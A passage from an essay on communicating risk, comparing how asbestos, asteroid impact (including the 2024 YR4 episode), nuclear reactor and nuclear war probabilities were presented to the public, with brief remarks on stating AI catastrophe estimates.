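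The effect of Stewart's criticism is harder to interpret. Part of the criticism concerned the size of the risk, since asbestos levels could be much higher than average during repairs. But Stewart mostly argued that the risk was unacceptable because the children had not chosen it, it might bring them no benefit, and accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. Stewart granted that the risk might be very low. A juror convinced only by the points about acceptability should have changed the verdict but not the risk rating, yet both went back up. Either the remark about repairs was very persuasive or people's ratings of "risk" also reflected how unfair the situation seemed. If they did, the earlier drop from 3.53 to 2.48 can't be attributed to better understanding alone.

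Stewart also missed a good objection, that the table mixes periods. The school's figure covers three years, while the one for diet drinks covers a lifetime. If the danger from the drinks builds up evenly over 70 years, three years of them carry a risk of about 7 in a million, which is about 30 times the school's risk rather than the roughly 740 times the table suggests. The table doesn't say how long people eat the peanut butter or live in the brick house. If it means 70 years for both, three years in the brick house carry somewhat less risk than the school, and three years of peanut butter carry only about twice the school's risk, not 48 times. Davis could then hardly have called the school's risk "a very small fraction" of that from peanut butter.

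The groups were small (30% of 27 jurors is eight people), and the effects were much weaker when Johnson (2002) repeated the trial with the same materials in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*. The comparison again lowered the ratings and the criticism again raised them, but only a minority of judgments shifted. In some versions the defense expert answered likely criticisms in advance. This seemed to "inoculate" jurors, who then changed their minds less when they read Stewart's statement. The technique would protect a misleading comparison just as well as a fair one, so its success doesn't show that jurors understood better.

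People's existing beliefs mattered far more than the table. Johnson (2004), in *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, varied the comparison for 309 people in the same imaginary trial. Concern about asbestos, together with beliefs such as that any exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer, explained 33% of the variation in how harshly people judged the case. Adding their personal characteristics and the features of the comparison raised this only to 36%. Comparing the hazards on several dimensions, such as illnesses and injuries as well as deaths, was the only feature of the comparison that still had a clear effect, and it made people more worried.

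### Telling very small risks apart

A more basic problem is that people struggle to distinguish one tiny probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's summary in *Probability Neglect* (2002), people offered to pay about the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They also offered about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these probabilities.

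Kunreuther and colleagues also compared the plant's risk with others, such as death in a car accident, to see whether people could then tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to do so. According to Sunstein, it helped to give people a great deal of information about several scenarios at different points on a probability scale.

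Comparing a plant's risk with driving alone shows only whether the plant is more or less dangerous than driving. If one plant has a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and another has a risk of 1 in 10 million, a listener who hears about either one learns only that it is safer than driving. Scenarios with risks above, below and between those of the two plants would show how far apart they are. Describing each scenario in some detail also gives people a situation to imagine and react to, which "1 in 10 million" alone does not.

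Even when people see several risks together, they may put them in the right order but have little idea how much larger one is than another. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. In an earlier study, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount despite a large difference in the risk. These payments were hypothetical, and limited budgets or a fixed idea of what safety should cost may also have affected the answers.

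Practical guides give similar advice for a different reason. A handout from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) recommends "bracketing" a risk between a larger one and a smaller one, because this feels more like trying to inform people than to corner them. Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, asks communicators whether they have included any risk smaller than the one they are discussing. The asbestos table fails that check because every other risk in it is larger than the school's. Someone who wanted to frighten parents could put the same figure beside a list of much smaller risks.

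### Conveying size without arguing for acceptance

People can check a claim that one risk is about a tenth the size of another, but size alone can't settle whether they should accept it. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the unrelated comparison in Roth's study did well because it described only the size of the risk and didn't tell people to accept it. In the manual, Covello and colleagues recommend admitting, when introducing any such comparison, that it is like comparing "apples and oranges". They also tell managers to acknowledge the company's interest and the community's right to take part in the decision.

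Johnson's 2004 experiment with 303 people tested whether claiming that the new risk is acceptable does any harm. For some participants, each comparison ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The sentence did not lower their ratings of the comparisons. People who never saw it were just as likely to think that the factory manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk. So leaving out the conclusion doesn't stop an audience from inferring it, at least when the speaker runs the factory. It is less clear whether an explicit disclaimer would, because Johnson didn't test one.

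The comparisons raised people's estimates of the factory's benefits but did not significantly change their estimates of its risks. People who read both the conflict scenario and the claim found the risk less acceptable than people who read the friendlier scenario. Across Johnson's studies, residents were much more interested in what a company was doing to reduce a risk than in how large the risk was.

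Taken together, the experiments support keeping the two claims apart, because a comparison can change how large people think a risk is without changing their verdict. The case for separating the claims does not rest on listeners punishing speakers who mix them. In the asbestos trial, most of the jurors who saw the table after giving a verdict lowered their rating of the risk but kept the same verdict. Someone who judged the table only by its effect on verdicts would have missed the change in ratings and called it a failure.

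### From personal risks to shared ones

Roth, Johnson, Slovic and their colleagues studied a handful of scenarios, mostly involving one factory and one school, and many of Johnson's participants were volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher organizations. The risks were small and mostly personal, such as a neighbor's chance of cancer or a student's chance of dying from asbestos. Even a serious accident at a chemical plant would harm only one area, and people elsewhere could still help.

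Comparisons that are both familiar and fair are hard to find for a civilizational risk. Familiar risks, such as smoking and driving, mostly kill people separately, so a table that listed them beside human extinction would hide the fact that extinction would kill everyone together. Large asteroid impacts are closer in scale, but most people have no better sense of their probability than of the one the speaker is trying to explain. A table also presents all its entries in the same way, so a reader who saw "AI: 10%" a few rows below smoking might assume that it rested on similar evidence, although researchers have counted deaths from smoking in large populations.

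People often compare AI risk with familiar risks to alarm others, not to calm them. Likening a 10% risk to a flight with a one-in-ten chance of crashing conveys the size of the risk well enough, but it also implies that the risk is unacceptable, just as the manager's remark about driving implied that a risk was acceptable.

Strong emotion may limit the effect of any comparison. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of either a painful electric shock or a $20 penalty. The probability made much less difference for the shock than for the penalty. If extinction provokes a similar reaction, people could learn from a good comparison how large a risk is but worry about it almost as much or as little as before.

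The manual's top-ranked comparisons avoid some of these problems because they compare a risk with itself at another time, or compare different people's estimates of it. For example, a forecaster could say that their estimate of AI risk has risen from 5% to 10% in a year. If both figures covered periods of the same length, they would refer to the same outcome and rest on the same kind of judgment. Listeners would learn that the forecaster had become more worried, but they would still need a familiar risk for comparison to judge how large 10% is.

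## Asteroids: average risk and the risk from one object

Astronomers have compared asteroid impacts, a civilizational risk, with familiar risks for decades. They give the public two very different figures that are easy to confuse. One is a person's average chance of dying in any asteroid impact, and the other is the chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth on a particular date.

### The average chance of death

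In 1994, the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a paper in *Nature* that compared impacts with other causes of death. Ball told newspaper readers in *Beware bolts from the blue* that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an air crash. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* includes a version of Chapman and Morrison's table, which gives the odds of dying as 1 in 20,000 for an air crash and 1 in 40,000 for an impact.

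Both versions fit the underlying estimate. According to *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, the chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization (more than 1.5 km across) hits the Earth is about 1 in several hundred thousand a year, and the impact might kill a quarter of humanity. If the annual chance of impact is 1 in 500,000, each person's risk of dying this way is a quarter of that, or 1 in 2 million a year, which comes to about 1 in 29,000 over 70 years. The lifetime risk would be 1 in 20,000 if the annual chance of impact were 1 in 350,000, and 1 in 40,000 if it were 1 in 700,000.

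Earlier estimates were even less certain. Chapman and Morrison, in *Risk to Civilization*, report that some members of a 1981 workshop put the chance that an impact destroys civilization at 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,000 in a lifetime. But they thought the yearly figure could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. The same conversion gives a lifetime risk between 1 in 60 and 1 in 200,000.

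The odds of dying from an asteroid impact match those of dying in an air crash only over a period such as 10 million years, long enough to include a very large impact. Tyson (1997), in *Coming Attractions*, counts about two dozen people killed by falling asteroids in 400 years, against thousands killed in the much shorter history of passenger flight. ATLAS's *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, a page from an asteroid survey run by the University of Hawaii, calls the comparison misleading because an average of about 1,000 deaths a year represents a billion deaths in one impact every few million years, with no deaths in almost every other year. (A billion deaths every three million years would average only about 330 a year, but this doesn't change the argument.)

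The average is still useful for deciding how much to spend on telescopes. But like any individual risk figure, it does not show whether people would die separately or together.

Surveys of the sky have lowered the average risk without making impacts any rarer. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, find that estimates of how often asteroids of 140 meters or more hit the Earth have stayed roughly the same for 80 years. But once astronomers have tracked an asteroid and shown that it will miss, it leaves the reference class of objects that might hit without warning. No known asteroid of 140 meters or more has a meaningful chance of impact, so the discoveries so far arguably remove 38% to 55% of the risk. Surveys have found a greater share of the larger asteroids, which are easier to see, so the average death rate has probably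 fallen further. Comets that take a very long time to orbit the Sun are much harder to catalogue, and the risk from them remains.

Nugent and colleagues also warn that averaging can hide the rare impacts with global effects, and suggest a different comparison. They simulated the orbits of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. At that rate, the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of 140 meters or more would produce an impact about every 11,000 years, or a 0.6% chance of one in a 71-year lifetime. One more or one fewer simulated hit would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

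Nugent and colleagues conclude that such an asteroid impact is more likely than an individual being struck by lightning, by their figures about 100 times more likely. But the asteroid figure is the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, while the lightning figure is the chance for one person. Lightning strikes about 277 people in the United States every year, so it is practically certain to strike somebody. Nugent and colleagues explain this difference and defend their choice, arguing that an impact anywhere would be a historic event that most of humanity would follow. They also show the possible deaths separately, from none if the asteroid falls in the ocean to mass extinction. However, someone who reads only the conclusion could easily think that an asteroid is more likely to hit them personally than lightning is.

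### Two scales for a single asteroid

When astronomers find an asteroid that might hit the Earth, they calculate which orbits fit the observations. The chance of impact is the share of those orbits that end in a collision, weighted by how well each fits. The reference class is therefore the set of possible orbits for that one asteroid, rather than a group of asteroids.

The Torino scale combines this probability and the energy of the possible impact into a whole number for the public. It runs from 0, for no chance of impact, to 10, for a certain collision likely to devastate the planet, as The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explains. In 2005, astronomers made the wording less alarming. Levels 2 to 4 had been described as "meriting concern", although further observations nearly always showed that such objects would miss. The label is now "meriting attention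 by astronomers". Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Under the revised wording, an object at this level merits attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than ten years away.

A Torino level is easy to remember and doesn't change with every new observation. It also comes with guidance on how much attention to pay, which a probability alone does not. But level 3 covers both a 1% chance and a 50% chance of local destruction, so people can't tell much about the probability from the level.

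Specialists use the Palermo scale as well, which compares the asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object at least as powerful hits before the same date:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [chance of this impact ÷ (yearly background chance × years until the date)]

Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth 20 years from now, and impacts at least as powerful happen once every 10,000 years on average. The background risk over those 20 years is 0.2%, so the asteroid's risk is five times the background risk, and its Palermo value is about 0.7. If the possible impact were 200 years away, the background risk would be 2%, twice the asteroid's risk, and the value would be about −0.3. A value of 0 means the two risks are equal, and −2 means the asteroid's risk is a hundredth of the background risk.

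The Palermo scale shows how unusual a threat is, which a probability such as 1% alone does not. But its logarithms and negative numbers make it hard for most people to use, and it doesn't indicate whether the background risk itself is worth worrying about.

Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the same idea more simply in the slides *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025). Asteroids of about 60 meters hit the Earth roughly once every 5,000 years, so a 1% chance of such an impact is a "1-in-50 year event". If the estimates are sound, about one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact hits the Earth. One hit in 5,000 years therefore implies a hundred such warnings in that time, or one every 50 years, provided astronomers spot every asteroid in advance.

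### The case of 2024 YR4

For twenty years, the most serious warning of this kind concerned Apophis, an asteroid about 375 meters across. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) that in late 2004, Apophis's chance of hitting the Earth 25 years later reached almost 3%. Within days, astronomers found images of it taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out that impact.

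The next such warning lasted much longer. On December 27, 2024, an ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across that was already moving away from the Earth. NASA later commissioned a review of the episode, Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, which gives these estimates:

| Date | Chance of impact on December 22, 2032 |
|---|---|
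| Soon after discovery | About 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 27 | Above 1% (Torino level 3) |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 20 | Below 1% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

Even the first estimate gave a Palermo value above −2, high enough that centers run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy checked each other's results before publishing. Their estimates of the impact probability still differed. At the peak on February 18, they were 3.1% from NASA's center, 2.8% from ESA's and 2.3% from the Italian group's.

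The 1% mark mattered because the UN-supported International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had agreed beforehand to issue a warning above that level. A few days before the estimates passed 1%, NASA's center estimated the probability of impact at about 0.5%, and ESA's estimated it at 0.99%. According to Farnocchia's slides, the centers agreed that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1% at the same time. That spared the public a confusing disagreement over whether the asteroid had reached the threshold.

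The first formal warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3% probability of impact, the exact date, and the broad band of ocean and land where the asteroid might fall. Few risk statements specify so clearly what they cover. ESA advised other European organizations to point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of no impact.

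NASA asked organizations not to publish detailed maps of the possible impact zone. Such a map shows where the asteroid would land if it hit, but leaves out the much larger region of space through which it could pass safely. An amateur scientist published a fairly accurate map anyway, but a newspaper redrew the zone to include several countries outside it, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

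The 3.1% impact probability depended on the available observations as well as on the asteroid itself. Had the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico not collapsed in 2020, it could have measured the asteroid's orbit by radar within days of its discovery. Specialists told Borzych that such measurements would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid below Torino level 3. In that case, the public might never have heard of it, even though its path would have been the same.

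### Why the estimate rose before it collapsed

The rise and fall come from geometry. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a line 1,000,000 km long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth covers 10,000 km of it. The chance of impact is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 500,000 km, with the Earth still on it, so the chance is 2%. More observations shorten it to 320,000 km, and the chance becomes 3.1%. The chance rises because the Earth takes up a larger share of a shorter line. The next observations leave a line of 200,000 km that doesn't include the Earth, and the chance drops to zero.

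Asteroids that pass fairly close to the Earth often follow this pattern, because new observations rule out the most distant possibilities first. Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?* (2025), by the asteroid researcher Toshi Hirabayashi, gives the same explanation with an ellipse instead of a line. If the asteroid is going to hit, the Earth stays inside the shrinking region and the probability climbs toward 100%.

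A rise in the estimate is therefore no reason to expect another rise. If the estimates are sound, 3% of asteroids with a 3% estimated chance of impact will hit, whether the estimate has just risen or fallen. The possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to today's estimate. For example, an asteroid at 1% might have a one in three chance of rising to 3% and a two in three chance of dropping to zero. If the chance of rising to 3% were higher, today's estimate should already be above 1%.

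### Forecasting the forecast

Astronomers can also estimate how the impact probability is likely to change. They simulate future observations for many of the asteroid's possible orbits and calculate what the estimate would be after each one. In mid-January, Farnocchia told Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defense officer, that there was a 70% chance of the estimate rising above 1%. It did two weeks later. Even so, the forecast was probably too high, because an asteroid at 0.5% should have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 1%. A 70% chance would have required a starting estimate of at least 0.7%, and NASA's center still estimated only 0.55% on January 21.

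On February 4, Farnocchia showed IAWN's steering committee a wider range of outcomes. The probability would probably drop below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view in the spring, but in the worst simulated case it rose above 20%. There was also a real possibility that a significant risk would remain when the asteroid faded, and astronomers would then have had to wait until 2028 for an answer.

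According to Borzych, these forecasts helped NASA's planetary defense office advise the agency's leaders. They are also relevant to deciding whether to act immediately. On February 5, the space agencies' planning group decided that it was too early to recommend a mission. It planned to reconsider around the end of April, when most of the data would be available.

The public heard a simpler version from Farnocchia, who told Billings, a journalist at *Scientific American*, that further observations would probably rule out the impact. That was correct and useful, but it didn't prepare people for the estimated risk to triple first. Officials were also less open about what would happen if the risk remained. *Scientific American*'s *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* quotes Patrick Michel, a leading scientist in asteroid deflection, who says that a mission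 to stop 2024 YR4 would have left no room for error. He says this was "something we didn't really say to the public", because experts were fairly sure that the risk would disappear.

### What the public made of it

Borzych reports that journalists often asked why the probability kept changing. According to one headline in the review's list of coverage, NASA had doubled the chance of an impact, as if the agency had made the asteroid more dangerous. After the risk had passed, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explained that the rise and fall had followed a well-understood pattern. This explanation would have been more useful in the first warning, in words such as: "The chance is now about 1%. It will most likely fall to almost zero by April, but it may rise to several percent before then."

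The review calls the episode generally a public relations success because the agencies were open and accurate and most reporting wasn't sensational. It examined 70 major articles to see whether they gave enough credit to NASA, ESA and their centers. It did not test whether readers understood what 3.1% meant, how large they thought the risk was or how worried they were. Hirabayashi's impression was less favorable. Students and colleagues had accurate information, but their questions suggested that they often needed more than that to understand the risk. Neither the review nor one researcher's conversations can show how many people interpreted the figure correctly.

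The same asteroid soon provided a second example of an estimate that rose and then collapsed. As the danger to the Earth disappeared, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose from 1.7% in late February 2025 to 4.3% in June. It stayed there because the asteroid had become too faint to observe, until the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculates that it will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, and rules out any impact with the Earth for the next century.

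ESA announced the result in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), but outdated estimates can keep circulating after evidence contradicts them. About six months later, on September 28, 2026, the news site bdnews24 published *Earth is in the clear* (2026), whose headline still said the asteroid could hit the Moon. Dating every estimate would help readers notice when one might be out of date.

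### What AI risk lacks

The 3.1% for 2024 YR4 and Hubinger's 10% for AI are both probabilities of an event that will happen once or not at all. But astronomers can list the asteroid's possible orbits and use well-tested laws of motion to calculate which ones hit the Earth. Three teams did this separately and got estimates between 2.3% and 3.1%. Nobody can do this for AI, and Freitas-Groff's estimates differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

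The asteroid's possible impact also had a fixed date, so by December 23, 2032, everyone would have known whether it had hit. Hubinger's decade has an end too, but the risk may remain after it. An asteroid follows the same path whatever people say about it, unless they send a spacecraft to move it, while the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do, including how they respond to the estimates.

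Asteroid risk differs from AI risk most in how quickly new evidence settles the question. The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth fell from 3.1% to 0.004% in six days, which ended the dispute over it. Whether it would hit the Moon took longer to settle, about a year, but astronomers knew which measurements would answer the question and when they could next make them. No single observation could settle the question of AI risk, and a year without a catastrophe would leave most of the disagreement in place.

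Forecasters of AI risk could still borrow the practice of saying how their estimates might change. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe could add that they expect their estimate to be 4% in two years if certain safety methods work and 20% if the methods fail. By the same rule about averages, a forecaster who thinks failure is as likely as success should give 12% today, the average of those two figures, instead of 10%. Listeners would learn what evidence to watch for and would have less reason to treat a later change as a sign that the forecaster had been careless or wrong.

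## Nuclear power and nuclear war: risk per reactor, per crisis and per year

Comparisons with meteors have also served to reassure people about nuclear power. In 1975, none of the United States' approximately 50 commercial nuclear plants had ever released a large amount of radioactivity, so engineers could not estimate the danger by counting past disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) calculated it instead. According to its executive summary, the 100 plants expected by about 1980 had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American city.

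The summary also compared the average person's yearly chance of death from various causes:

| Cause | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

By these figures, motor vehicles were more than a million times as dangerous as reactors.

### Why officials wanted a comparison

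A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It gave only a rough judgment of the probability, with the caveat that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* how critics of nuclear power seized on the death toll. An update in 1965 put the toll at perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not publish it.

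The commission had tried to put the update in context by adding probabilities, but the regulatory staff considered both estimates useless. One, a contractor's estimate based on very little operating experience, showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. The other estimate put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year.

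When the commission tried again in 1972, it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing reactors with risks people accept every day, such as cars and elevators. According to Wellock, this section became the executive summary.

### How the summary arrived at 1 in 5 billion

Rasmussen's team broke accidents into steps. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens next if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backward to the faulty parts or human errors that could have caused it. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 such breaks, both happen together once in 100,000 years. The team combined thousands of such sequences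 with data on weather and population to estimate how many people would die.

The resulting figure of 1 in 5 billion covers only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. The summary separately reported cancers that radiation can cause decades later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it estimated 170 extra cancers a year among ten million people who might receive some exposure, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted thirty years. The study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths from an accident of the same probability.

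The team left later deaths out of the comparison because it had no similar data on the long-term effects of fires or car crashes. The main report's version of the table specified early deaths, but the summary's version was headed only "Average Risk of Fatality by Various Causes".

The figure is also an average over the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a current or planned reactor. If each of them has a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident each year, the expected number of deaths is 0.003 a year, or about one every 330 years. As with asteroids, the average doesn't show how unevenly the deaths would be distributed. The most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody, while the worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterward.

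Averaging over all 200 million Americans would have made the individual risk look ten times smaller, so averaging only over people living near reactors was not a trick to make reactors look safe.

The table also listed calculated figures beside figures based on recorded deaths. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans in 1969, or roughly 1 in 4,000, while the reactor figure came entirely from the model. The summary's graphs included an estimate that the reactor probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but its table of individual risks gave no range. Like the asbestos table in the mock trial, it did not show which entries rested on large numbers of recorded deaths.

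### The same study, counted by reactor

A few pages later, the summary gave a much less reassuring number. The chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary also included the figure for 100 reactors, 1 in 200 a year, but no figure for the decades that a plant might run. The main report also gave an upper bound for the core-melt risk, about six times its best estimate.

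| | Best estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, one year | 0.005% | 0.03% |
| 100 reactors, one year | 0.5% | 3% |
| 100 reactors, thirty years | 14% | 59% |

The study that gave a person living near a reactor a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year also implied about a one in seven chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country within thirty years. Both can be true because most meltdowns in the model killed nobody. People living near a reactor can use the first figure to judge their own safety, at least from early death. The second is more useful to a government or an electricity company that must plan for an evacuation, the loss of a plant and the public's reaction.

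News reports blurred the difference between a core melt and an accident that kills many people. In January 1979, *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the American television news program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described the study's major finding as being that "a serious nuclear accident" was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. The meteor comparison applied only to accidents with at least 1,000 early deaths. By the study's figures, a core melt was 5,000 times more likely than such an accident, and many viewers would surely have called a core melt serious.

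At the same rate, 1,000 reactors would have a 1 in 20 chance of a meltdown each year, but the study team called this calculation invalid because later reactors would probably be safer. That is a reasonable objection to assuming a constant risk, but any of the other reactors might also have been more dangerous than the two the team analyzed in detail.

The core-melt figure surprised experts most. Wellock writes that they had long treated the chance of a meltdown as one in a million. The draft study put it at 1 in 17,000, which he says "broke the spell" of the older number. Officials had wanted a study that would calm the public, but it found that meltdowns were far more likely than they had assumed, though usually less deadly.

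### The review and the withdrawal

Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, presented the first results to Congress in 1974. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that she compared the chance of a major accident to drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Anyone can calculate poker odds exactly from the number of cards in the deck, so the comparison conveyed the size of the risk but made the estimate seem more precise than it was.

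In 1977 Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw nuclear policy, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they praised the study's method and thought regulators should use it more. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

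One reason was how the study treated failures with a common cause. In the pipe and cooling example, multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if 1 in 100 is the chance that the cooling fails given whatever broke the pipe. An earthquake might break the pipe and disable the cooling together, making the combination far more likely than once in 100,000 years. Lewis and colleagues found that the study had handled earthquakes badly for this reason, and were not convinced that it could dismiss earthquakes or fires as minor risks.

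Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most sharply for its presentation. Reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs as early deaths and to mark where the curves for other hazards passed from recorded disasters to extrapolation. The team did neither. Lewis and colleagues also thought that the summary had a soothing tone and that it implied the risks were acceptable, although its text said that the study made no judgment on that.

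The review also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes on how people treat small risks. The French naturalist Buffon had argued that a 1 in 10,000 chance is negligible, because a man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. Keynes replied that such a man ignores the figure because he knows he is in good health, and that he would be less calm if the state drew lots to kill one person in 10,000 immediately. His health puts him in a safer reference class than "men of 56", but it would not improve his odds in the lottery. Living near a reactor is similar to being in the lottery, since good health or careful habits do little to protect people there.

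In a 1975 press release, the commission called the study's estimate of the overall accident risk "objective and meaningful" and repeated the figure of 1 in 5 billion. On January 18, 1979, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the risk estimate as reliable. The full statement accompanies a letter by Lewis (1979), one of the commission's lawyers and not the physicist who led the review.

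The withdrawal was also easy to misread. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Harold Lewis explained that reactors were no less safe than before, but that people knew less about their safety than they had thought. Henry Kendall, a physicist and critic of the industry, said that the claim of proven safety had been demolished. He was right that the study no longer proved reactors safe, and he conceded that nobody had proved them unsafe. John Taylor, of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, pointed to twenty years without a death from a nuclear accident at a power plant. That record was accurate but far too short to confirm a risk as low as 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

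### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, about two months after the withdrawal, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A pump failed, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators did not realize what was happening because their instruments showed the valve as closed. According to Bartel, the public received no significant dose of radiation.

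The study had identified this kind of accident as a major danger. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

Three Mile Island was a much weaker test of the core-melt figure. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of operation for the largest commercial reactors. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 1.5% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, and about 9% at the study's upper bound. The accident is therefore some evidence that the best estimate was too low, but one accident can't establish the true rate. The study proved more useful for ranking the ways a reactor could fail than for informing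 the public about how safe reactors were.

### Nuclear war: one crisis, one year or two decades

Nobody can test the leaders who might start a nuclear war the way engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves. The risk estimates also come in units that are hard to compare.

The best-known figure is for a single crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, reported in his 1965 biography *Kennedy* that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Converting this per-crisis risk to a yearly rate requires an assumption about how often such crises happen. If the world has had one in the 81 years since 1945, Kennedy's odds imply about 0.4% to 0.6% a year. If it has had three equally dangerous crises, they imply 1.2% to 1.9%. It is also unclear which outcome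 the odds describe, because a war between the two countries might have stayed conventional. On the other hand, Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, built a yearly estimate from such crises in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happens about once in 50 years, or 2% a year. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for that use growing into a full-scale war. Multiplying the three gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war each year. This range leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm in calmer times. For all routes together, Hellman has suggested about 1% a year, reasoning that one war in ten years seems too pessimistic and one in a thousand too optimistic. At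 that rate, a child born today would have about a 55% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 80 years.

Other researchers ask people to forecast the risk up to a fixed date. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years, and the average answer was 29%. No attack happened, an outcome that had a 71% chance under that forecast. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 forecasters with strong track records.

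| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | The Soviet Union goes to war | 33–50% in one crisis | 0.4–0.6%, with one such crisis since 1945 |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale nuclear war that starts with a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, all routes | Full-scale nuclear war | About 1% a year | About 1% |
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
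| Institute's experts | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Institute's forecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |

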